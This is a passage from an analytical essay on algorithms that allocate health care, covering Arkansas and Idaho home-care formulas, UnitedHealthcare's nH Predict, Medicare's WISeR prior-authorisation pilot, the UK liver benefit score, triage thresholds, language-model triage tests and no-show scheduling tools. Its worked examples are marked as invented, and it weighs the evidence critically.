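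The plaintiffs won on a narrower question than whether the algorithm measured need. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had failed to give the public adequate notice before adopting the formula, and barred its use until the state had made the rules properly, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state proposed an emergency rule, which a legislative council approved the same week. A contempt order followed, but the Supreme Court overturned it in April 2019. By then the formula had reduced hours for many of the programme's 8,800 recipients, Arkansas Online reported.

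A ruling about notice can delay a bad formula but doesn't improve it, because the state could meet the court's objection by publishing the same rules properly.

### Home-care budgets in Idaho

A federal case in Idaho examined the tool itself in more detail. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were in the state's Medicaid programme for supporting people outside institutions. An assessor filled in a form on needs such as feeding, toileting and mobility, and software used the answers to calculate a yearly budget. For one plaintiff, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

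The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built this software from 3,512 records of past participants. Staff discarded about 1,300 records that were plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody, or lacked assessments or payment totals, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The state used 733 records, about one in five. The software relied on what Medicaid had already paid for each person, so it had the weakness of any cost target, because someone who had gone without help in those years would look cheap to support.

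The state defended the tool by arguing that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones, and that hundreds of people could have too little even if the average looked adequate. The state's own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of budgets were inadequate, affecting roughly 360 to 540 people. They knew the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it, and they had never checked how many budgets were actually too small.

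Participants could once ask for a person to reconsider the budget the software had set, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. People presumably asked when they had grounds to, so the 62% can't be applied to all budgets. The state then abolished these reviews, which had been catching the errors.

The court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered more safeguards, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that participants gained clearer explanations of changes to their budgets, copies of their full assessment records, and a written standard for getting a higher budget. Progress after that was so slow that in 2024, twelve years after the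 case began, the court appointed a special master to speed it up, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

### nH Predict and length of stay

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans with public money, and one of them, UnitedHealthcare, faces a lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. A length-of-stay model has to learn from how long earlier patients stayed. If some of those patients left because their insurer stopped paying, their short stays would lower the model's estimate of how long later patients need care.

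Plaintiffs have alleged, but not shown in court, that this happened with nH Predict. When they filed their class action in November 2023, Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that they accused UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients, and that the case could cover thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

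A claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" was circulating again in September 2026. In the complaint, 90% is the alleged share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. As with Idaho's 62%, the people who appealed were not a random sample, so the figure can't give the error rate for all denials, let alone for the software's predictions. It could still indicate a serious problem, particularly if many patients with equally good cases never appealed.

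Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the case has survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to turn over internal information. Neither step is a ruling on whether the tool wrongly denied anyone care, but the information may finally allow someone to check.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

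Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval before a doctor treats a patient. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for services that the government considers prone to overuse, such as nerve stimulation, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes. Private technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, invited them to use AI.

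The pilot targets a real problem. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order more, and an unnecessary back operation wastes money and can hurt the patient. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this incentive in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but criticises the pilot for the barriers it puts in patients' way.

In WISeR, the contract bases the companies' pay on a proxy, whatever the software predicts. CMS wants to prevent wasteful care, but it calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, explains that a company can therefore earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. Refusing a necessary operation can count the same as refusing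 a useless one under this measure.

CMS added two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The appeal rule is a strong deterrent only if most wrongly refused patients appeal. Old or ill patients may not, and some will give up. In an invented example, a company earns 10% of each avoided payment, so it earns $500 by wrongly refusing a $5,000 procedure. If one patient in ten appeals and nine in ten of those win, the company loses the fee in 9% of such cases and still makes $455 on average. This calculation leaves out any other penalties, including the risk that CMS will intervene.

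CMS intervened between January and March, writing to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, according to letters described by Hanson. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. The reports of harm are worth investigating, though they don't establish how many patients the pilot harmed. In a party-line vote in July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

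The first study of the pilot's effects came out in October. Over the first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports these figures in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* and notes that the data include patients who are not on Medicare. The fall among Medicare patients may therefore have been larger. If they made up half the patients and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall for them.

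Levin-Scherz calls the targeted services low-value care but allows that some patients might benefit. A service can be low-value on average and still be right for a particular patient. The pilot reduced use, which is what CMS pays the companies for, but the study could not determine whether the care that patients went without was needed, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services*.

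### Five years of survival

The UK's method for allocating donated livers suggests that predicting health instead of costs helps health systems but isn't enough. NHSBT, the NHS body that allocates donated organs, ranks most adult patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, whose definition doesn't include cost. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with the particular liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list without it.

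However, the five-year limit can change who gets the liver. Suppose a transplant would raise a 30-year-old's chance of being alive in five years from 60% to 90%, and a 65-year-old's from 30% to 80%. The older patient gains 50 percentage points and the younger gains 30, so the older patient gets the liver. Suppose also that, if they survive those five years, the younger patient can expect to live another 30 years and the older another 10. The transplant then adds an average of 9 years after the five-year mark for the younger patient (0.3 × 30) and 5 for the older (0.5 × 10), and counting those years would put the younger patient first.

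These numbers are made up, but the direction of the change is real. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that donor livers moved from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. The same change evened out death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a defence of the scheme, also reports that deaths on the list fell in the first two years, without worse survival after transplant.

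The score did much of what its designers wanted. Its fairness to younger patients depends on whether a health system should save the most lives over the next five years or add the most years of life. Greater accuracy cannot settle that question, but choosing a five-year target commits the system to the first goal, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### The case for written rules

Donor livers are scarce and no state pays for unlimited home care, so somebody has to decide who gets what. Without a formula, the decision falls to nurses and doctors, who also have habits and biases and rarely write down how they weigh each factor. Two nurses might give the same person different hours of care, and the patient would have little to challenge. Federal officials took roughly this view in Arkansas. When the court blocked the algorithm, they told the state they would not approve "a subjective methodology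 such as professional discretion" in its place, Arkansas Online reported.

I find the argument mostly convincing. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the risk score because it had a definite target, and the manufacturer could test a different target on millions of patients. It would be much harder to find and change the equivalent bias in thousands of doctors. NHSBT has also changed the liver score. It updated its estimates in October 2022 and, after discussion in a monitoring committee, set the weight for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in May 2023, according to its later monitoring report.

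A formula gets checked only if someone has access to it and a reason to look. Participants in Idaho's program got the details of their budget tool through years of litigation, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs had to sue to get internal information about nH Predict. The staff who ran Idaho's tool had the access they needed but never counted the people whose budgets it set too low.

A useful check on WISeR would be to have clinicians who earn nothing from refusals review a random sample of refused requests and decide which patients needed the treatment. Counting successful appeals would miss the patients who gave up. The sample should also include requests that doctors withdrew, because a long delay can stop treatment without a denial.

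## Triage algorithms and the threshold for urgent care

A triage tool that predicts medical need directly, rather than through a proxy, can still send urgent patients away. Someone has to decide how likely an emergency must be before the service acts on it, and an understaffed service has a reason to set that threshold high.

A triage tool turns a patient's answers to questions into a risk score, then compares the score with a threshold to determine the type of care, such as A&E, a GP appointment or self-care advice. Many tools have several thresholds. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool introduced at three American emergency departments, which estimates each arriving patient's chance of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends one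 of the two most urgent of five categories. Otherwise, the chance of admission guides the choice among the other three. A nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and can overrule it.

### What a missed case costs

The best place for a threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Take a patient with probability *p* of having an urgent problem. If the tool flags her, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't, the expected cost of missing her is *p* × C(missed case). The two are equal when *p* reaches

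*t* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed case))

and above *t* it is cheaper to flag her. (Treating an urgent patient costs money too, but the service should be doing that anyway, so the formula leaves it out.) The formula also assumes that the score is a true probability. If one in ten patients with a score of 5% turns out to be urgent, a threshold that looks right on paper will be too high in practice.

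In an example with invented prices, a false alarm costs a £40 appointment and a missed case costs £760 in extra staff time later. The threshold is then 40/(40 + 760), or 5%. Adding £7,200 for the harm to the missed patient raises the cost of a missed case to £7,960 and lowers the threshold to 40/(40 + 7,960), or 0.5%. An algorithm that counted only staff costs would therefore not flag a patient with a 2% chance of an emergency, although it would if it also counted the harm.

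The threshold rises further if another organisation pays for the extra staff time that missed cases require. A GP practice whose missed patients end up in hospital may bear none of the cost. C(missed case) is then zero and *t* is 1, so the practice saves most by flagging only patients the tool is certain need urgent care.

### Ten thousand requests

In this larger invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them urgent, and can run the same software at a cautious or a lean setting. The last three rows use the prices above.

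| | Cautious | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 60% | 80% |
| Patients flagged | 4,110 | 2,130 |
| False alarms | 3,920 | 1,960 |
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Cost of errors, staff time only | £164,400 | £101,200 |
| Cost with harm to missed patients | £236,400 | £317,200 |
| Cost with harm to delayed patients as well | £393,200 | £395,600 |

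Moving from the cautious to the lean setting nearly halves the number of patients clinicians must see and raises overall accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, but it also triples the number of missed urgent cases. A manager who looked only at workload, staff costs or accuracy would choose the lean setting.

The two settings classify 1,980 patients differently, and 20 of these patients, or about 1%, are urgent. That share is above the 0.5% threshold and below the 5% one, so the choice of setting depends on whether the harm to missed patients counts.

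The bottom row adds £40 to each false alarm for the harm to other patients who wait longer, which makes the totals for the settings almost equal. So the lean setting isn't always wrong. A service that flagged 4,110 people without the staff to see them could leave its urgent patients waiting among thousands of others. But any argument for the lean setting should be based on an estimate of that harm, which a business case based only on hours saved doesn't include.

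### My NHS GP

The new triage tool in the NHS App, which the government's ten-year plan calls "My NHS GP", will apply a cut-off of this kind to requests from across England. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes what happens to a request that goes to clinicians. The tool may ask for photos, and it writes a summary to help with diagnosis and priority. A clinician reviews it, and the practice replies by phone or text. For these requests, the main danger of a low priority is a longer wait. Patients the tool sends straight to another service may get no such review.

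NHS England piloted the tool at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, a rural practice with 23,000 patients across four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, which benefits anyone who still has to ring. But NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*.

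*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that online requests to English practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, so a move from phone to online would be unsurprising. If 29 of every 100 callers switched to the app, the phone queue would shrink by 29%, but the practice would have just as many requests to deal with. Whether or not callers switched, the queue's length doesn't indicate whether urgent patients reached the right place.

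NHS England has openly tied the tool to patient demand and a lack of money. In March 2026 a reporter asked Liz Clow, its digital products director, about hesitancy among patients and clinicians. She replied that demand was here to stay and that "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways, according to Pulse's *'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. She also said that NHS England was starting with a couple of practices and would then run trials with very small groups of users. Less than four months later it announced the national rollout. According to HTN, the first 200,000 patients are in London.

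A shortage of money is a good reason to look for cheaper triage, but it has no bearing on whether this tool is safe. The public would apparently accept slower adoption. *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that 72% of respondents to a Health Foundation survey wanted strong evidence requirements for AI even if this delayed new tools.

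The University of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences is evaluating an AI triage system at the same Sussex practice until August 2027, though it has not said whether this is the system NHS England piloted. The system considers each patient's medical history as well as their symptoms, so two people who describe the same pain can get different priorities. This added information could raise sensitivity and specificity together, which moving a threshold cannot do. The department plans to measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care, value for money, and the experience of patients and staff, but its announced outcomes do not include missed urgent cases.

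### Online triage in general practice

Few researchers have tested this kind of triage on real patients. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies and found four. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or generative AI, so the results may not carry over to newer tools.

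| Tool | Patients compared | Compared with | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish symptom checker | 877 | Nurse's rating | 17.2% |
| Dutch out-of-hours app | 126 | Telephone nurse's rating | 11% |
| Canadian symptom checker | 581 | Doctor's rating | 2% |
| American COVID-19 self-triage tool | 16 who went to an emergency department | Attendance within 48 hours | 12.5% |

The rates aren't comparable because the Canadian one counts only missed urgent cases that could have caused harm, while the Finnish one counts every rating lower than the nurse's. The Finnish tool's sensitivity was only 62.6%, but the research team reported that 97.6% of the tool's ratings were safe, because the team accepted most of the lower ratings as safe enough. It reviewed the other 21 cases individually and found that none had put a patient at risk. A supplier could therefore describe the same 877 assessments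 as 17.2% under-triaged or 2.4% unsafe, and both figures would be correct.

The miss rate also depends on the denominator. In the invented example, the urgent requests missed at the lean setting make up 0.3% of all requests but 15% of urgent ones, and a supplier could truthfully report the first figure.

The better results are hard to trust because they come from small samples. The Canadian tool caught all ten emergencies, but a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got a safe-triage rate of 91%, but the confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, too wide to show whether the tools are safe. No study checked whether accuracy differed between patient groups, even where the researchers had collected the data to do so.

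When a triage tool disagrees with a nurse, the tool isn't always wrong. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026) cites mis-triage rates of 15% to 33%, so a tool does not have to be perfect to match current practice. But it does have to be compared with current practice on the same kind of patient.

English general practices began using AI triage before its accuracy had been established. By March 2024, about 200 had switched on the AI triage function in Patchs, an online consultation system, according to the University of Manchester's *‘AI Triage Impact’ Statistical Analysis Plan* (2024). That study looks at whether the function reduces delays in urgent care. The university is also planning four years of research on the function's accuracy and fairness. The public record of that project, *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence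 triage in primary care*, states that "we don't know how accurate it is".

### Where triage has improved

The evidence from emergency departments is stronger, partly because hospitals soon find out which patients needed intensive care. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami et al., 2026) pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adults. The models had an AUC of 0.874, which means they would score a patient who became critically ill above one who didn't about 87% of the time. In four studies that compared AI directly with usual triage, AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

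AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to tell how many patients it will miss at the threshold it chooses. Ashour and colleagues therefore modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases, with 45 to 120 more false alarms. At worst, that is ten extra false alarms for each additional critical case found, compared with 98 in the invented example. Most hospitals should accept that trade-off if the projection holds up in real departments, though few of the underlying studies reported how their models performed at particular thresholds.

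After the three departments introduced the American tool described above, the share of patients in the two least urgent categories, who often go to a fast-track area, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, with about 16 minutes of the reduction attributed to the tool after adjustment for other changes, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits. Shorter stays are good for patients, but the share of low-urgency ratings could have risen either because the tool recognised minor illness better or because its thresholds for urgent care were too high. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on the later outcomes of the downgraded patients.

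Levin and colleagues also calculated what such a tool is worth to a hospital. If it speeds up a crowded department by 5% and most of the hospital's costs are fixed, the hospital can pay up to $66.02 a visit and break even. If costs rise with every extra visit, as public policy analysts usually assume, the figure is $4.69, about a fourteenth as much. Neither calculation includes the patient's perspective, so neither counts the cost of a missed emergency. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the tool or for its parent group, and two of them receive royalties from it.

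*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports far larger benefits. This randomised trial divided 18,000 adults equally between AI-supported triage and two standard scales. Compared with the Manchester Triage System, AI-supported triage cut the odds of dying in the department by 61% and reduced complications from 10.25% to 4.42%. That is a huge effect for a change in how staff sort patients. If the confidence interval comes from a simple comparison of the two groups, it implies that roughly 6% of the Manchester group died in the department, which would be extraordinary for a general A&E. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the benefit.

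Software can also help with the narrower task of predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit. In a test on 46,912 emergency visits, a model correctly predicted 70.8% of admissions, against 64.8% for triage nurses, and was more accurate overall, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. But a patient can need a bed without needing a doctor in the next ten minutes, so the prediction is more useful for finding beds early than for deciding who is seen first.

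An older trial in Copenhagen suggests that good predictions don't always change decisions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) describes software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When it flagged a possible arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher got an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

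### Thresholds inside language models

The point at which a typical chatbot recommends A&E instead of an appointment depends on its training and instructions. Nobody sets this threshold as a number, and it can change without anyone intending it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 scenarios, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. Three doctors set the correct urgency. The tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suitable for home care, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). A different threshold would have reduced one of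 these errors and increased the other, so the tool seems to have trouble distinguishing urgent cases from mild ones.

The headline figure of 51.6% is weaker than it looks, however, because it rests on only four scenarios. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that it came from 33 of 64 answers to two scenarios about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. When they gave the basic versions of these scenarios to six other models, with the original instructions, the models under-triaged in 8 of 48 answers, all for the same asthma scenario.

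The original test required the tool to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma case to test how much that mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 answers when choosing a letter and in all 25 when writing freely. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

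Free text didn't help in general. On rewritten versions of the four original emergencies, the under-triage rate was 50% with free text and 21% with a forced letter. But every free-text error was advice to be seen the same day, which counted as under-triage because the scale had no same-day option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours".

These results make 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. They should still concern a health system that wants to buy one, because a seemingly harmless choice of format can affect who goes to A&E. A triage tool that sends people to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E also has to turn its assessment into one of a few fixed options. A buyer would therefore need to test the exact product with its own list of destinations, and again whenever the supplier changes the model or the list.

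A patient's wording can also affect triage. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with doctors and found that even strong models failed to recommend needed care, recommended unnecessary care, and changed their advice when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. Two patients with the same illness could be directed to different levels of care because they write differently.

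Patients also leave things out. Someone who types only "I feel dizzy" may have stood up too fast or may be having a stroke, so the safest next step is usually to ask a question. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that tests should hide important facts and check whether the model asks for them. It also proposes scoring that penalises both missed emergencies and needless escalation, weighted by their unequal consequences. This would put the ratio from the threshold formula into the test, and a supplier could no longer improve its score by missing more of the rare urgent cases. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) more modestly recommends reporting the number of missed urgent cases beside the accuracy figure, which buyers could require immediately.

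Some triage errors can be corrected later. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a language model under-triaged 24.6% of 248 patients in a simulated outpatient queue, mostly by rating routine complaints as low instead of medium urgency. The paper recommends a rule that patients be reassessed once they have waited too long for their condition, which is sensible but protects only people who are still in the queue.

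### Patients who leave no record

When the tool sends a patient to a pharmacy or tells her to rest at home, she leaves the queue. If the advice was wrong, she may ring the practice again, go to A&E, see a private doctor or get worse at home. The practice will probably learn of a repeat call, but it may never connect the other outcomes with the request it turned away.

In the invented example, the lean setting missed 30 urgent patients. If 10 of them contact the practice again, 12 go to A&E and 8 do neither, the practice's own records will show 170 urgent patients flagged and 10 missed. That gives a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 85%, so the lean setting looks about as safe as the cautious one really is. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises because clinicians examine the patients whom the tool flags, and so discover which were urgent, but nobody examines the rest.

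The published studies have the same gap. Alamoudi and colleagues found that none of the four studies in general practice assessed adverse events or followed patients over the long term. The absence of reported serious harm from the tools is therefore not very reassuring. In the Dutch study, 4,456 people responded, but the researchers could compare the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

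Later hospital visits are an imperfect check on triage decisions. In the American COVID-19 study, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not attend an emergency department within 48 hours. Some were presumably false alarms, but others may have ignored the advice or gone somewhere the researchers couldn't see. Similarly, a patient told to stay at home who never appears in the hospital's records may have recovered or died. Cardiac arrest, the subject of the Copenhagen trial, is easier to study because an ambulance crew usually discovers a missed case within minutes.

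The lean setting leaves 7,870 people unflagged, of whom 30, or about one in 260, are urgent. A practice that phoned ten of these redirected patients a week would therefore find no urgent cases in most weeks. Linking each request to later A&E visits, admissions and deaths would reveal many more of the missed cases. The planned Single Patient Record might make that easier, although NHS England did not present it as a check on triage when it announced the programme.

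## Appointment, theatre and bed scheduling tools

After triage, software can help decide which patients get which hospital clinic appointments. Much of this software aims to reduce missed appointments. In one year, patients in England missed 8 million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments (6.4%), at an estimated cost of £1.2 billion, according to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024). London's hospitals had a rate of 9.5%, or 106,356 missed appointments in a month, according to the NHS's *Reducing DNAs Toolkit for London* (2025).

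A missed appointment wastes time that someone on the waiting list could have used, and the patient who misses it goes without care. When a model predicts that a patient probably won't turn up, the clinic can book a second patient into the slot or help the first one attend. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that double-booking lets the clinic see more people but doesn't help the patient who missed care.

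### How overbooking software decides who waits

In the usual system, a machine-learning model estimates each patient's chance of attending from records such as past no-shows. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best schedule, then assigns patients to slots. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain that it looks for the schedule with the lowest cost, where

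cost = *a* × patients' waiting time + *b* × idle staff time + *c* × overtime

and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that reflect how much each kind of lost time matters.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has four patients and three 20-minute slots, so it double-books the last slot. Two of the patients come from a group that misses 30% of its appointments, and two from a group that misses 10%. If both patients in the shared slot attend, one waits 20 minutes and the clinic finishes 20 minutes late.

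| Patients sharing the last slot | Chance of a clash | Expected waiting (minutes) | Expected idle time (minutes) | Expected overtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the 30% group | 0.49 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| One from each group | 0.63 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Both from the 10% group | 0.81 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 16.2 |

Double-booking the 30% group is best on every measure, so the optimiser selects it whatever the weights. It reduces idle time because patients who often miss appointments leave more slots empty when they are booked alone.

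A patient from the 30% group who attends will find the other patient there 70% of the time and go second in half of those cases. The average wait is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 minutes. Patients from the 10% group don't wait. Those who wait have kept their own appointments, but are delayed because other people with similar records often miss theirs.

Shanklin and colleagues warn that this can reinforce itself. Patients who have waited a long time may be less willing to come back, and the next model will learn from their absences. As with the proxy targets described earlier, the records then partly reflect how the system treated people.

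### Longer waits for Black patients

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than other patients. Standard scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer. The optimiser puts anyone with a high predicted risk of not attending into an overbooked slot or the slot just after one, so it can produce this gap without being programmed to treat Black patients differently.

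The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, later reported the results.

| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | None |
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
| Predict without zip code, employment or marital status | 10% | 4% |
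| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant gap | 1% |

Removing social data from the model still left a racial gap in waiting times, because a patient's past no-shows also correlate with race. The most successful change kept the same predictions but altered the optimiser's objective to count the waiting time of the racial group that would otherwise wait longest, rather than everyone's total waiting time.

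In the invented example, patients in the worse-off group wait 7 minutes on average if the two patients from the 30% group share a slot, 9 minutes if the two from the 10% group share, and 4.5 minutes if the clinic pairs one patient from each group. If waiting has enough weight, the mixed pair scores best under the new objective. Total waiting then rises from 9.8 to 12.6 minutes, which is a much bigger loss than 1%. But a real clinic has many more patients and slots to rearrange, which is probably why the researchers could close the gap with such a small loss.

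Harris called the change "a rare win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release. That is a little generous, because some patients still get the double-booked slots. In the example, the 10% group's average wait rises from nothing to 3.5 minutes. The press release also presents the 30% gap as a finding about doctors' offices in general, although it comes from one clinic's data. The researchers tested their method on simulated and real data, but a clinic that adopted it might get different results. The clinic would also have to use patients' race when allocating slots, which some people would reject on principle and which may be illegal in some places.

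*Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analysed appointments for 42,795 patients at SickKids, a Canadian children's hospital. No-shows and waits of more than an hour both varied with income and the number of caregivers. The study didn't test whether scheduling caused the long waits, but overbooking based on predicted no-show risk could add to them.

### Reminders, transport and another time

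A clinic can also use the prediction to offer help, so that a high risk score works in the patient's favour.

Some of the trial evidence for this is good. *Prediction without intervention* cites a review that included three randomised trials of phone calls to patients selected by a model. The median relative risk was 0.61, so the middle trial found 39% fewer missed appointments. The article also criticises researchers for continuing to build new models while seldom testing what a clinic should do with them. Reported accuracy in one set of 52 publications ranged from 52% to 99.44%, and the article calls the top of that range unbelievable for human behaviour. High accuracy means little here, as with rare emergencies in triage, because most patients attend.

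Results from everyday practice have been weaker. In *From prediction to practice*, a hospital's scheduling staff phoned 274 patients at high risk of missing an MRI scan. Of these, 21.9% missed it, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients in a control group. Among the patients phoned, 18.4% of those who answered missed their scans, against 26.7% of those who didn't answer. People who answer the phone may simply be more likely to turn up, and the overall result suggests that this explains most or all of the difference.

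With NHS England funding, London South Bank University evaluated DrDoctor, an appointment system used by NHS hospitals. The software appeared to predict no-shows accurately, and staff were supposed to call the patients it flagged or send them extra texts. The evaluators found no detectable improvement in attendance in three specialties at two NHS trusts, and did not recommend the tool for those trusts. Staff had made few calls, so the evaluation is a better test of extra texts and voicemail than of phone conversations.

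The evaluation's design was unusually careful about patients. Its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an artificial intelligence hospital appointment management system* (2021), required DrDoctor to be better than existing practice on cost and efficiency and non-inferior on clinical outcomes, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. The researchers asked patients about anxiety, depression, physical health and adverse health events. They found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it didn't make them more satisfied.

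*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why such tools disappoint. It followed nine outpatient services at a large NHS trust in 2024. The trust had bought an American model and asked clerical staff to phone the patients it rated most likely to miss their appointments. No-shows fell significantly in three services, but all three were also trying other ways to improve attendance. Four services took part in a second phase, and no-shows fell significantly in one, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

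The share of patients phoned may have affected no-show rates. One service phoned 39% of its patients in the first phase, and its no-show rate fell from 10.0% to 7.2%. In the second phase it phoned 8%, and the rate was 10.3%. However, another service that phoned 39% saw almost no change.

The business case assumed that the calls to prevent no-shows would need no extra resources, because staff were already in contact with patients. But the work often went to ward clerks and medical secretaries who had other jobs to do. Some calls lasted 20 seconds, and most staff skipped the script for offering transport or an interpreter. When patients did ask for transport, staff often didn't know how to book it.

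The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model because of concerns about bias, but the way staff used the list brought back similar problems that an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed. Some staff openly avoided phoning patients who didn't speak English. All three observers also noticed staff who seemed to be quietly skipping people, such as those whose names were not obviously British.

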